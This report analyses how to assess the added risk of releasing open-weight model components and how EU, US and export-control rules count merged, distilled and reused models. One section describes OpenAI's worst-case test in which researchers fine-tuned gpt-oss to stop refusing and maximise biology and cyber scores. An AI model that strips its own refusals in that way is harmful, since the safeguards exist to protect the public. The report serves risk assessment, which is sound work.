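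This approach can still miss a combination of four or five components that is harmless until the last one is released. Missing a good combination can also make a new component's contribution look too small or too large. In the worked example, a tester who got only 55 out of the encoder and language model together would conclude that the encoder adds 15 points instead of 30, and that the pair is under the limit. If the tester instead underestimated what the public could already do, the new component would seem to add more than it does. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it is still unclear how to estimate rigorously the worst that a model could do after realistic tampering.

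Retesting is also limited because nobody can recall published weights. Assessors can still use the results to warn defenders and to identify which unpublished component would complete a dangerous combination, so that they know to look for it.

### The marginal-risk test in 2024

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warned that people could combine an open model with other AI models to make a system with new abilities, both narrow and general. Most later policy work addressed the simpler question of how much risk releasing one model adds to what already exists.

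*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing how much risk open models add. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk without open models, and describes the existing defenses. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, on threats ranging from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six had left the analysis incomplete.

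"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" found in a preliminary analysis that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. Open models added considerable risk in the creation of fake sexual images of real people, because nonexperts could make the images much more easily and users could get around any guardrails.

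The finding on software flaws assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders wouldn't change dramatically, and such an assessment can quickly go out of date. By April 2026, Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, according to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

In July 2024, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) set three conditions for calling a risk marginal:

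- Publishing the weights makes the risk greater than keeping them closed would.
- The risk is greater than with other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models.
- Future releases would add to the risk from weights that are already public.

The third condition is close to the formula v(S with i) − v(S). The second condition fits components badly because NTIA defines the models in question as having at least about ten billion parameters, and most encoders and adapters are far smaller. NTIA acknowledges that many highly capable open models also fall below that size. It concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, but it didn't rule out restrictions later.

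### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, before publishing the language model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI assessed the release against both a fixed limit and existing models. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. In biology, OpenAI defines "High" as giving novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats.

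In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They played the attacker, using OpenAI's training methods, and trained the model to stop refusing requests and to score as high as possible in biology. They made another version for cybersecurity.

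| Baseline | Tests | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| o3, a closed OpenAI model | Four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on three |
| Open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking | The same four | About level with the best or slightly ahead on three, clearly ahead on one |
| o3 | Biology tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio | About level on average |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing | The SecureBio tests | About 3 to 5 points better |
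| o3 | Hacking competition problems | Worse |
| o3 | Simulated computer networks | Both 0% without hints |

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", and it reached the same conclusion about the fine-tuned gpt-oss. On the second question, it found that another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests as gpt-oss did without fine-tuning or browsing. The fine-tuned version was generally the most capable open model in the comparison, but Wallace and colleagues considered the added risk small, and OpenAI published the weights.

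OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, gpt-oss. The other open models might also have improved with the same fine-tuning, so the comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead and errs on the side of caution.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with the other models one at a time, which could have hidden some of the risk. They list combining it with other language models as one method that might have raised its scores. The marginal contribution depends on what the new model adds to all the others together, which can be more than its lead over the best of them. The difference may be small for a complete language model, but for a component it can be the entire contribution. In the worked example, the encoder scores 5 and the public language model scores 40, so a comparison of separate scores would suggest that the encoder adds nothing, even though its marginal contribution is 30.

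### Newer practice in 2026

Thinking Machines tested its open model Inkling against a similar baseline before publishing it in July 2026. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organizations early access, and fine-tuned the model to bring out its worst-case abilities. Inkling's results on the internal tests were similar to those of other open models, and the company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

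Thinking Machines calls a finding that a model doesn't advance the frontier "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's image and audio input, or the ease of customizing it, would make existing harmful abilities easier to use. The same question applies to small components, because an adapter may leave the best public score unchanged and still let someone with a cheap computer reach a score that used to require a much larger model.

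Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Inkling's final training phase used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. An assessor who compares Inkling with K2.5 is therefore using one of Inkling's sources as the baseline, and both models will be part of the baseline for the next release.

The Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.3 more gradually. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company presented the model on 14 August but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. It released the weights two weeks later.

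How large a step GLM-5.3 was depends on which model it is compared with. On CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, it scored 84.5, which is 7.3 points above the previous version, GLM-5.2, but only 0.7 above Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting flaws, it scored 54.4, up from GLM-5.2's 24.4, though the best closed models were still ahead.

Using a closed model as the baseline makes an open release look safer, but *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a provider can quickly withdraw a closed model, while nobody can withdraw an open one. A comparison that is accurate on the day of release could therefore be wrong a month later if the closed model has been withdrawn.

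Z.AI and the social enterprise Concordia AI published guidance on such decisions in November. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing a model with existing ones and running a worst-case test that covers merging and distillation as well as fine-tuning. Models that exceed the best closed ones should get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while those well below them need only simplified tests. Developers should retest after a material change to the training data, architecture, tool use or release method.

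This is more thorough than a single comparison before release, but it has three gaps for components. The framework covers only general-purpose models near the frontier, so most encoders and adapters would fall outside it. It lists merging as a way to defeat a model's safeguards, which is a narrower concern than whether merging adds abilities. It calls for retesting when the developer's own model changes, but a component may become dangerous because of something another developer publishes. The framework does recommend periodic reviews of how capabilities have accumulated across releases, which could catch some of these cases.

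### When each release raises the baseline

The main objection to marginal tests is that every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose public components can reach a score of 40, and each new release may add up to 5 points. If six developers each add 4, the public total reaches 64 without anyone breaking the rule. In general, the contributions of successive releases add up to the whole increase:

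(v₁ − v₀) + (v₂ − v₁) + … + (vₙ − vₙ₋₁) = vₙ − v₀.

A limit of c points per release therefore allows an increase of n × c after n releases, and nothing limits n.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares judging releases by their marginal risk to boiling a frog slowly, and warns that small increases in risk could eventually lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* adds that developers can pass the test by taking smaller steps, and that if ten companies each add 1% in a month, the risk rises by 10%. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning about their own method.

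Company policies could make the problem worse. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their safety frameworks that they consider risk relative to competitors' models. If one company released a model with weak safeguards, another with a similar model might lower its own.

Components also make it easier to split an improvement into small releases. A developer with a 12-point improvement could try to publish it as four adapters that add 3 points each. But a marginal test can detect a sudden jump. In the worked example, the language model adds 65 points when the encoder is already public, far more than any sensible limit per release.

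Defenders of the marginal test can reply that refusing a release prevents no harm if people can already do the same things without it. NTIA, for example, wanted to avoid treating open models more strictly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. This argument is convincing for a component that adds nothing, such as the second encoder, but much less so for one that adds a little. NTIA also says that releasing an unsafe system isn't made wise by the fact that equally unsafe ones exist.

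Another reply is to keep the marginal comparison but fix the baseline at a set date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers don't consistently say which they use. With a fixed baseline, the six releases of 4 points each would count as a total increase of 24 points. The drawback, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), is that fixed standards could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

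*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a parallel in European transport rules, which require a new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art. The same rule gives less protection when applied to open models, because a new model is available alongside all the earlier ones, whereas a new railway signaling system usually replaces an old one.

The acceptable level may also change. Tse and colleagues argue that the same model can be above or below a risk threshold depending on how well society can withstand the harm. If software companies fix flaws faster, for example, a score of 60 on a hacking test may be less worrying than it was a year earlier. A fixed limit would then be too strict, but an assessor should want evidence that defenses have improved before raising the limit.

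Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk, which seems the most sensible answer. For a component, that means estimating both the total capability people could reach with it and how much of that total the component adds. This is harder once public components have passed the limit. If they can already score 70 and the limit is 60, every later component would fail an absolute test, including those that add nothing. An assessor who wants to allow components that add nothing has to distinguish them from those that add a little, and the tests may not be precise enough. Some scores in the gpt-oss study had confidence intervals several percentage points wide, so a component that added 3 or 4 points could look the same as one that added none.

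## How do AI laws and guidelines count merged, distilled and reused models?

An aggregation rule adds up the compute behind each part of a combined model and compares the total with a threshold. This takes far less work than testing every combination. The European Union has such a rule for models made from other models' weights, but it leaves out most of the compute behind a distilled model.

The EU's AI Act lets anyone publish a general-purpose model but places duties on the "provider", the person or organization that puts it on the European market under their own name. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarize the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Providers of openly licensed models are exempt from some of the documentation duties,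 unless the models pose systemic risk.

### Two thresholds

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That is hard to measure, so under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The draft set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts.

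The test is only indicative. A speech transcriber trained with 10²⁴ FLOP meets it because it produces text, but the Commission would not treat it as general-purpose if transcribing is all it does well. A chess program trained with the same compute fails the test, as would an image encoder such as CLIP, however much compute its developer used. A model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually broad.

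The second threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. Above it, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model matches the most advanced ones and so poses systemic risk. The provider can dispute this, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The guidelines are not legally binding, but according to the European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, they guide enforcement, which has included fines since 2 August 2026. The official text is dated 18 July 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) gives the date as 18 July 2026, which is probably a slip but could refer to a revised version.

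The 10²⁵ threshold may also change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were about to exceed the threshold. If it were raised, larger combinations of models would stay below it.

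### What the annex counts

The counting rules are in paragraphs 118 to 122 of the guidelines' annex, which the document's own cross-references number three lower.

- Paragraph 118 gives "training compute" two meanings. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it covers only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's weights. When the question is systemic risk, it means the cumulative amount.
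- Paragraph 119 explains "cumulative". As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.
- Paragraph 120 deals with synthetic data that isn't public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.
- Paragraph 121 covers merging, averaging and starting from existing weights. The compute that trained those weights goes into the cumulative total.
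- Paragraph 122 lists what providers can leave out, including the training of parent models used in distillation, the generation of public synthetic data, safety tests, and failed experiments that only taught the researchers something.

### A joined model and a distilled one

Suppose a language model took 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and a vision encoder took 6 × 10²³. Each is below 10²⁵. If a developer joins them, the total is

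9.5 × 10²⁴ + 0.6 × 10²⁴ = 1.01 × 10²⁵,

so the joined model passes the threshold. The joining itself hardly matters. At the scale of Zyphra's vision-language model, it would add about 2 × 10²¹.

Suppose the developer instead trains a new student from scratch with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, teaching it to copy the language model's answers and the encoder's image vectors. The compute used to train the two teachers no longer counts, so the student is at a fifth of the threshold.

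Generating the teaching material also adds to the total unless the developer publishes the data, because paragraph 122 exempts public synthetic data. Writing text takes roughly two operations per weight per token, a third of what training takes, so a language model with 100 billion weights adds 2 × 10²³ operations by writing a trillion tokens. If the developer discards nine tenths of the output and so needs ten trillion tokens, generation adds 2 × 10²⁴ and brings the total to 4 × 10²⁴.

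The difference makes some sense, since the joined model contains both parts' weights and the student contains neither. A student with a fifth of the compute may also be much weaker. But under the rule, the count depends on where the weights came from rather than on what the model can do, so a student that matched the joined model would still have a much lower count.

The exemption does not cover the compute used to train the student's starting weights, which paragraph 121 counts. In nearly all the successful distillation experiments, the student began as a pretrained general model. Someone who distills specialists into a large published model must therefore include that model's training compute in the total. The exemption helps most when the student starts as a small model or is trained from scratch, but the evidence that distillation can produce a general model is weakest in those cases.

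Totals this close to the threshold are also uncertain. The guidelines accept a provider's best estimate if it is within 30%, so a developer could honestly estimate the joined model's total at 8 × 10²⁴ and conclude that it falls below the threshold.

### What the wording leaves open

The annex doesn't specify whether a shared base counts once or several times. Training a language model with eight billion weights on 36 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the annex's formula of six operations per weight per token. If someone merges twelve fine-tuned versions of that model, as Hitit and colleagues did with public models, and the base counts once, the total stays near 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the base counts once for each version, the total is about 2.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, even though the merge may be barely better than its base. Counting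 once is the more sensible reading, because the pretraining happened only once and the Act refers to computation actually used.

It is also unclear how paragraph 121 applies to the lower threshold, because the paragraph mentions only the cumulative count. Suppose someone joins an encoder and an unrelated language model, each trained with 6 × 10²² FLOP. The sum is 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to suggest a general-purpose model. But paragraph 118 counts only compute that directly updated weights "in the model", and it is arguable whether that includes updates made before the joined model existed.

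Answers that a teacher model writes for offline distillation fit the paragraph on synthetic data, but the annex doesn't mention on-policy distillation, where the teacher only supplies probabilities. The general rule in paragraph 119 suggests that the teacher's compute during the student's training should count, since it contributes to what the student can do. An undated list of answers from the European Commission repeats that compute used to generate private synthetic data counts, but compute used to train the model that generated it doesn't. The list doesn't address on-policy distillation.

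Two parts of the guidelines conflict for developers who distill their own models. Paragraph 23 treats all development by the same provider after one large pretraining run as part of the same model, and it lists distillation and merging among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. A small student model might therefore share its teacher's classification, even though paragraph 122 excludes the teacher's training from the count.

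Paragraph 23 helps address deliberate splitting. If a developer pretrains one general model and publishes ten narrow fine-tuned versions, the Commission regards them all as one model. The same reasoning should apply if a developer trains a general model the way EMO was trained and publishes its experts in separate groups. It wouldn't apply to an encoder and a language model from separate pretraining runs.

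### Who answers for the combination

A combined model can pass a threshold without anyone taking on the duties that come with it. The Commission treats someone who modifies another provider's general-purpose model as the provider of the result only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough guide is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

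For the language model in the example, a third of the training compute is about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An outside developer who downloads the model and attaches the encoder might use 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Even if the encoder's training counted as part of the modification, the total would be only 6% of the language model's training compute. The joined model would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, but under the one-third guide the outside developer wouldn't be its provider, and the two original developers never put the combination on the market.

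The compute guide suits merging even less well, because merging needs almost no training even when the merged model becomes much more capable, as Sakana AI's did. The Commission could still apply the underlying test of whether the model's capabilities have changed significantly, but it would then have to measure those capabilities, which the compute guide was meant to avoid.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is instead fixed at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. For a model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP, a modifier who knows that figure can use about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP before becoming a provider, while one who can't determine it has a limit of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a hundred times lower.

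Modifiers who become providers have to document only the modification and the data they used for it, unless the original model poses systemic risk. In that case, they take on the full safety duties for the new version. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the threshold is high enough that most fine-tuning won't make anyone a provider.

Under the guidelines, if a consortium has different organizations develop a model and then puts it on the market, the coordinator is usually the provider. This would apply to a project like FlexOlmo if the coordinator published the assembled model. If contributors published only their experts and users assembled them themselves, the assembled model might have no provider.

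### Proposals for closing the loopholes

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines ways to gain capability without a matching rise in counted compute, and suggests a correction for each. It was written before the Commission published its guidelines.

For fine-tuning, they look for the smallest amount of extra training that detectably improves a model. Using published scaling results, they assume that a model's loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, and that a 2% fall is large enough to distinguish from noise. The required compute is then

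0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original, an increase of 14.4%. They round this up to 15% and propose counting fine-tuning, in one round or several, once it exceeds that share. By the same formula, the EU's one-third line corresponds to a fall in loss of about 4%.

The calculation describes ordinary extra training on broad data and is of little use for assessing a targeted change such as a tiny reasoning adapter. A threshold set at a fixed share of compute can identify a developer who retrains a model under another name, but it will miss most low-compute ways of unlocking an ability.

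They estimate that distillation can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten, and they propose two remedies. One would regulate every student model whose teacher was above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. The other would lower the threshold tenfold for models that learned from other models, to 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU.

In the worked example, the first remedy would have no effect because neither teacher reaches 10²⁵. The second would cover the student, at 2 × 10²⁴. But tenfold is a generous estimate of the saving. Some of the evidence for it comes from students that were smaller than their teachers but may not have been equally capable. A direct comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos also cite found a saving of 60%, which is a two-and-a-half-fold reduction. Many developers now train partly on other models' outputs, as Thinking Machines did for Inkling,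 so a tenfold reduction could also apply to models that gained very little from their teachers.

They also discuss model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained weights to a trained model and trains the larger result, much like adding an expert module. They estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute and would lower the EU threshold for such models to 5 × 10²⁴, or to 2 × 10²⁴ under cautious assumptions. Paragraph 121 already counts the compute used to train the original weights, which partly addresses the problem.

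In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting everything a developer spent on a project, including teacher models, discarded versions of the model and data preparation. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose Chinese developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of R1, which V3 had partly learned from.

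They would exempt open resources that a developer gets free from others, because the compute behind a downloaded model is often impossible to trace and anyone can already get public resources without effort. To stop developers from publishing half-finished work and then reusing it uncounted, they suggest still counting resources that the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before the new project began. Organizations in a formal partnership would count as one developer.

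The table applies this approach and the EU's to the worked example. Totals are in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the EU threshold is 10. They exclude the small amounts of compute used to join the parts and generate data.

| Case | EU guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A developer joins two models it has just trained | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| A stranger joins two free public models | 10.1 | about 0 |
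| A developer distills two models it has just trained | 2.0 | 12.1 |
| A stranger distills two free public models | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Exempting the stranger is reasonable if the aim is to measure what someone adds, because the important decision was made earlier, when someone published the second part. But neither approach requires the publisher of that part to count a compatible model that someone else had already released.

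The look-back period would stop a developer from publishing a base model one month and building on it the next, but the developer could avoid it by waiting seven months. Unrelated developers would escape it, as would partners who kept their cooperation informal, and regulators would have to prove any hidden agreement. Casper and colleagues also mention regulating developers or families of models instead of single models, but leave the details to others.

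### How American rules treat derivatives

The early American rules covered reuse in much less detail. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had more detailed provisions. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million. Its definition of a "covered model derivative" included a copy of a covered model combined with other software. The fine-tuning and derivative provisions applied only when the starting model was covered, so developers could have combined several smaller models without triggering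 them.

California's later law, SB 53, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. Attaching an encoder could well be a material modification, but the definition doesn't specify whether the encoder's own earlier training counts, and it doesn't mention the training of a teacher model. The law applies to people who themselves used, or intend to use, that much computing power. Someone who merges models downloaded from other developers would therefore fall outside it, which makes the law closer to the approach of Casper and colleagues than to the EU's.

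The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered distillation. A distilled model would have counted as a frontier model if it cost over $5 million and its teacher had used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. A model distilled from two teachers that were each below those teacher thresholds would not have counted under this clause. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the act brought it much closer to California's law, so the June text is more useful as an example of a distillation clause than as a guide to current law.

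The federal government also tried to control the export of model weights. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which again set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. The export control had covered only closed weights, so it did not limit publishing a model or its parts.

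## How do export controls treat parts, subsystems and kits?

Governments have dealt with reassembly in export controls for much longer than in AI law. They publish lists of goods, software and technical know-how that need an export license. Officials who stop a company from selling a missile abroad must also decide how to treat the engine, the guidance unit and the bolts. They have tried several ways of handling parts, and some would suit model components better than others.

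### Listing the main parts beside the whole

The Missile Technology Control Regime's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) is a shared list that a group of governments apply through their national laws to limit the spread of missiles. Category I, the most sensitive class, contains complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. It also contains the main subsystems usable in them, such as rocket stages, large motors, re-entry vehicles, and guidance sets accurate to within 3.33% of the range (10 km at a range of 300 km). Category II covers smaller parts, materials and tools, such as nozzles, propellant tanks and precision ball bearings.

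Under the guidelines described in the *MTCR Handbook*, governments should nearly always refuse to license Category I exports and may never transfer the facilities for producing them. American practice has become somewhat more flexible. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, the president told agencies in a January 2025 memorandum to allow more case-by-case review.

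Many of the subsystems have their own thresholds. A solid-fuel motor belongs to Category I if its total impulse, which is thrust multiplied by burning time, is at least 1.1 million newton-seconds, equivalent to 50,000 newtons for 22 seconds. Engineers can measure this on a test stand without the rest of the missile. A vision encoder has no equivalent figure because the capability it adds depends heavily on the language model that receives its vectors.

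Under the annex, officials rate a complete missile by its maximum capability. They calculate its range with full tanks, the most favorable trajectory and no wind, and they account for the extra range a rocket gains from a lighter load. A manufacturer therefore can't escape Category I by advertising a rocket as carrying 600 kg for 280 km if it could carry 500 kg for 300 km. OpenAI followed the same principle when it fine-tuned gpt-oss to test the worst case before publishing it.

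The list also covers the integration of subsystems. Software that coordinates several subsystems of a Category I missile is a Category I item, and Category II includes the know-how for integrating guidance, flight control and propulsion. These controls help because integrating a missile is difficult, whereas joining an encoder to a language model is easy by comparison.

### "Specially designed" and "usable in"

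No list can name every part, so drafters also use general phrases. In the missile annex, "usable in" covers anything suitable for a given purpose, whatever its maker intended. One example in the annex is a military-specification memory circuit, which would work in a guidance system. "Specially designed" is much narrower. Equipment made for a missile meets that definition only if it has no other function or use.

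American regulators define "specially designed" differently, in two steps that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* call "catch" and "release". The bureau is the Commerce Department office that controls exports of civilian and dual-use goods. The State Department controls military goods, and its version of the definition, in the eCFR's *Specially designed*, catches any item whose development gave it the properties responsible for the controlled performance. It also catches any part or software for use in or with a listed military article. The second step releases a part that meets any one of five conditions:

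1. The State Department has formally decided that the part falls under the Commerce Department's rules instead.
2. It is a fastener or similar basic item, such as a screw, spring, wire or washer.
3. It has the same function and performance, and an equivalent form and fit, as a part used in an unlisted product that has gone into production.
4. Its developer knew that it would be for use in both listed and unlisted products.
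5. Its developer made it for general purposes, with no particular product or type of product in mind.

To use either of the last two conditions, the developer needs documents from the time of development that prove it.

Suppose a release rule listed every general model above some threshold, including those already public, as the controlled whole. The table shows how each wording would probably apply to those models' components.

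| Component | "Usable in" | Missile annex's "specially designed" | US "specially designed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| General image encoder, such as CLIP | Covered | Not covered, because it has other uses | Caught, then released |
| Expert module trained for a listed model | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Adapter that makes a listed model answer in rhyme | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Connector between an encoder and a listed model | Covered | Covered | Covered, unless the rule releases connectors as it does screws |

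All three wordings cover the rhyming adapter, because they depend on whether a part fits the controlled product rather than on how much it adds. The US definition is the most useful model because it explicitly releases ordinary parts. A release rule could treat connectors like screws, since anyone can get either.

The fourth condition would be too generous here, though. A company could record during development that its encoder was for sorting photographs as well as for chatbots. The encoder would then qualify for release even if the company knew it would complete a controlled model.

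### Following a part into the finished product

When someone builds a controlled part into another product, regulators have to decide whether the control still applies. For military parts, the U.S. Department of State's *Part 120—Purpose and Definitions* says the control still applies unless the regulations provide otherwise. In 2006 Boeing agreed to pay $15 million over airliners it had exported without State Department licenses. The airliners needed licenses because each contained a small gyroscope chip that was on the military list.

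The Commerce Department treats most ordinary parts the opposite way. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 770*, a bearing "loses its identity as a bearing" once it is inside a machine, and the exporter needs only whatever license the machine requires. That rule doesn't apply if the exporter put a part into the machine to get around a license requirement. Encryption products keep their own status inside a computer or other equipment, except in products specially designed for medical use.

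American rules can also cover foreign products that contain American parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* exempts products in which controlled American content is only a small share of the value, called the "de minimis" level. The limit is 25% for most destinations and 10% for the most restricted ones. If a foreign company builds a $100,000 machine with $20,000 of controlled American parts, the share is 20%, so the company can sell it to most countries without regard to the American rules, but the rules apply to sales to countries with the 10% limit. Some parts bring a product under the rules in any amount, including many military parts in products bound for countries under an American arms embargo.

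The *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) relies on judgment instead of a percentage. An exporter may not get around the controls by putting a listed component inside an unlisted product if the component is the product's "principal element" and a buyer could feasibly remove it or use it for something else. Officials weigh quantity, value and technological know-how. The European Union leaves this rule out of one of its lists of restricted exports to Russia, so the rule is a policy choice rather than a general principle of export law.

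A percentage works badly for model weights. Published files are usually free, so they have no prices to compare, and other measures of a part's share give different results. In the earlier example of training compute, the encoder accounts for 0.6 of the joined model's 10.1 units, or 6%, which would fall under either American limit. In the example of test scores, adding the encoder raises the best public score from 40 to 70, so it accounts for 43% of the final score. Officials applying a principal-element test could consider both figures, but they would probably decide that the language model is the principal element.

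Under another test in the missile annex, a system that contains a Category I item also belongs to Category I, unless nobody can separate, remove or duplicate the item. Encoders and expert modules would clearly stay controlled, because people already take encoders out of finished vision-language models and reuse them. A task vector is harder to recover after merging, since the merged file contains only the sum. But anyone can duplicate the whole file, so the exception would rarely apply to published weights.

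One export-control rule about technical knowledge nearly covers distillation, even though the student model contains no part of the teacher. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, American technology keeps its American origin when someone abroad redraws it, consults it or mixes it with other technology. Under an equivalent rule for models, a student would inherit its teacher's status. The EU's count of a student's training compute, by contrast, excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

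### Parts that are meant to add up

Some controls apply to parts because of what several of them can do together. Entry 4A003 of the American control list sets a performance limit for computers. Paragraph c, which was still in the rules in June 2026, also covers electronic assemblies specially designed to combine processors so that their total performance exceeds the limit.

If the limit were 100 and each circuit board provided 30, four boards together would exceed it. The entry can cover the boards even when the exporter ships them unassembled. A note exempts boards designed for a product family whose largest configuration stays within the limit.

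This approach would suit FlexOlmo, whose contributors design their experts to work with one anchor. An assessor could estimate what the largest planned configuration would do and judge each expert by that estimate. The approach doesn't suit an encoder like CLIP, whose developer never planned a largest configuration.

The American controls on AI chips had to deal with splitting more directly. The October 2022 rule restricted chips partly by interconnect speed, which is how quickly they exchange data with one another. As CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains, Nvidia legally designed chips for China around that limit. In October 2023 the government dropped the interconnect test and added performance density:

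performance density = total processing performance / chip area in mm².

Rhodium Group's *All In* gives the main thresholds. A chip needed a license for export to China if its total processing performance was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one.

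Suppose a chip scores 4,800 and has an area of 800 mm², so its density is 6. If the manufacturer divides it into three equal chips, each scores 1,600 and has an area of about 267 mm². Their density is still 6, so all three remain restricted. If the manufacturer divides it into four, each chip scores 1,200, which is below the 1,600 minimum, so none are restricted. The rule makes splitting less useful but doesn't entirely prevent it. The thresholds determine which chips need a license, not whether the government grants one. In January 2026, the government began to consider case by case whether to allow exports to China of some chips above the thresholds, including Nvidia's H200.

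A density measure is attractive for model components because dividing a model reduces the training compute behind each piece but can leave a ratio unchanged. However, it's hard to find a ratio that would identify the right files. For example, improvement per trained parameter would rank the 13-parameter reasoning adapter near the top, although most of the adapter's effect comes from abilities the base model already has.

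The 2022 chip rule also included a catch-all for anything elsewhere on the control list that met the chip limits. Exporters objected that it would be burdensome and perhaps impossible to follow, and one commenter estimated that the new rules affected tens of millions of items. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the catch-all with new paragraphs in nine named entries.

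A release rule for "any component that could take a public model over the threshold" would have the same problem. Everyone who uploads an adapter would have to consider how it might combine with millions of other files. A short list of component types would be much easier to follow, but regulators would have to update it whenever someone invented a new way of joining models.

### Kits and unassembled machines

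Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's interpretations, a complete but unassembled machine counts as the machine, so an exporter can't avoid a license by taking it apart and packing the pieces together. Spare parts shipped separately need a license only if their own control-list entries require one.

One of these interpretations closely matches the problem of an encoder and a language model that each pass a threshold. A computer shipped with add-on boards for controlling machine tools may need a license even when neither the computer nor the boards would need one alone. But when an exporter ships a control unit or a machine tool separately, officials classify it without regard to the other parts of a possible system. Splitting a shipment to avoid a license raises questions of intent, which fall under the law on evasion.

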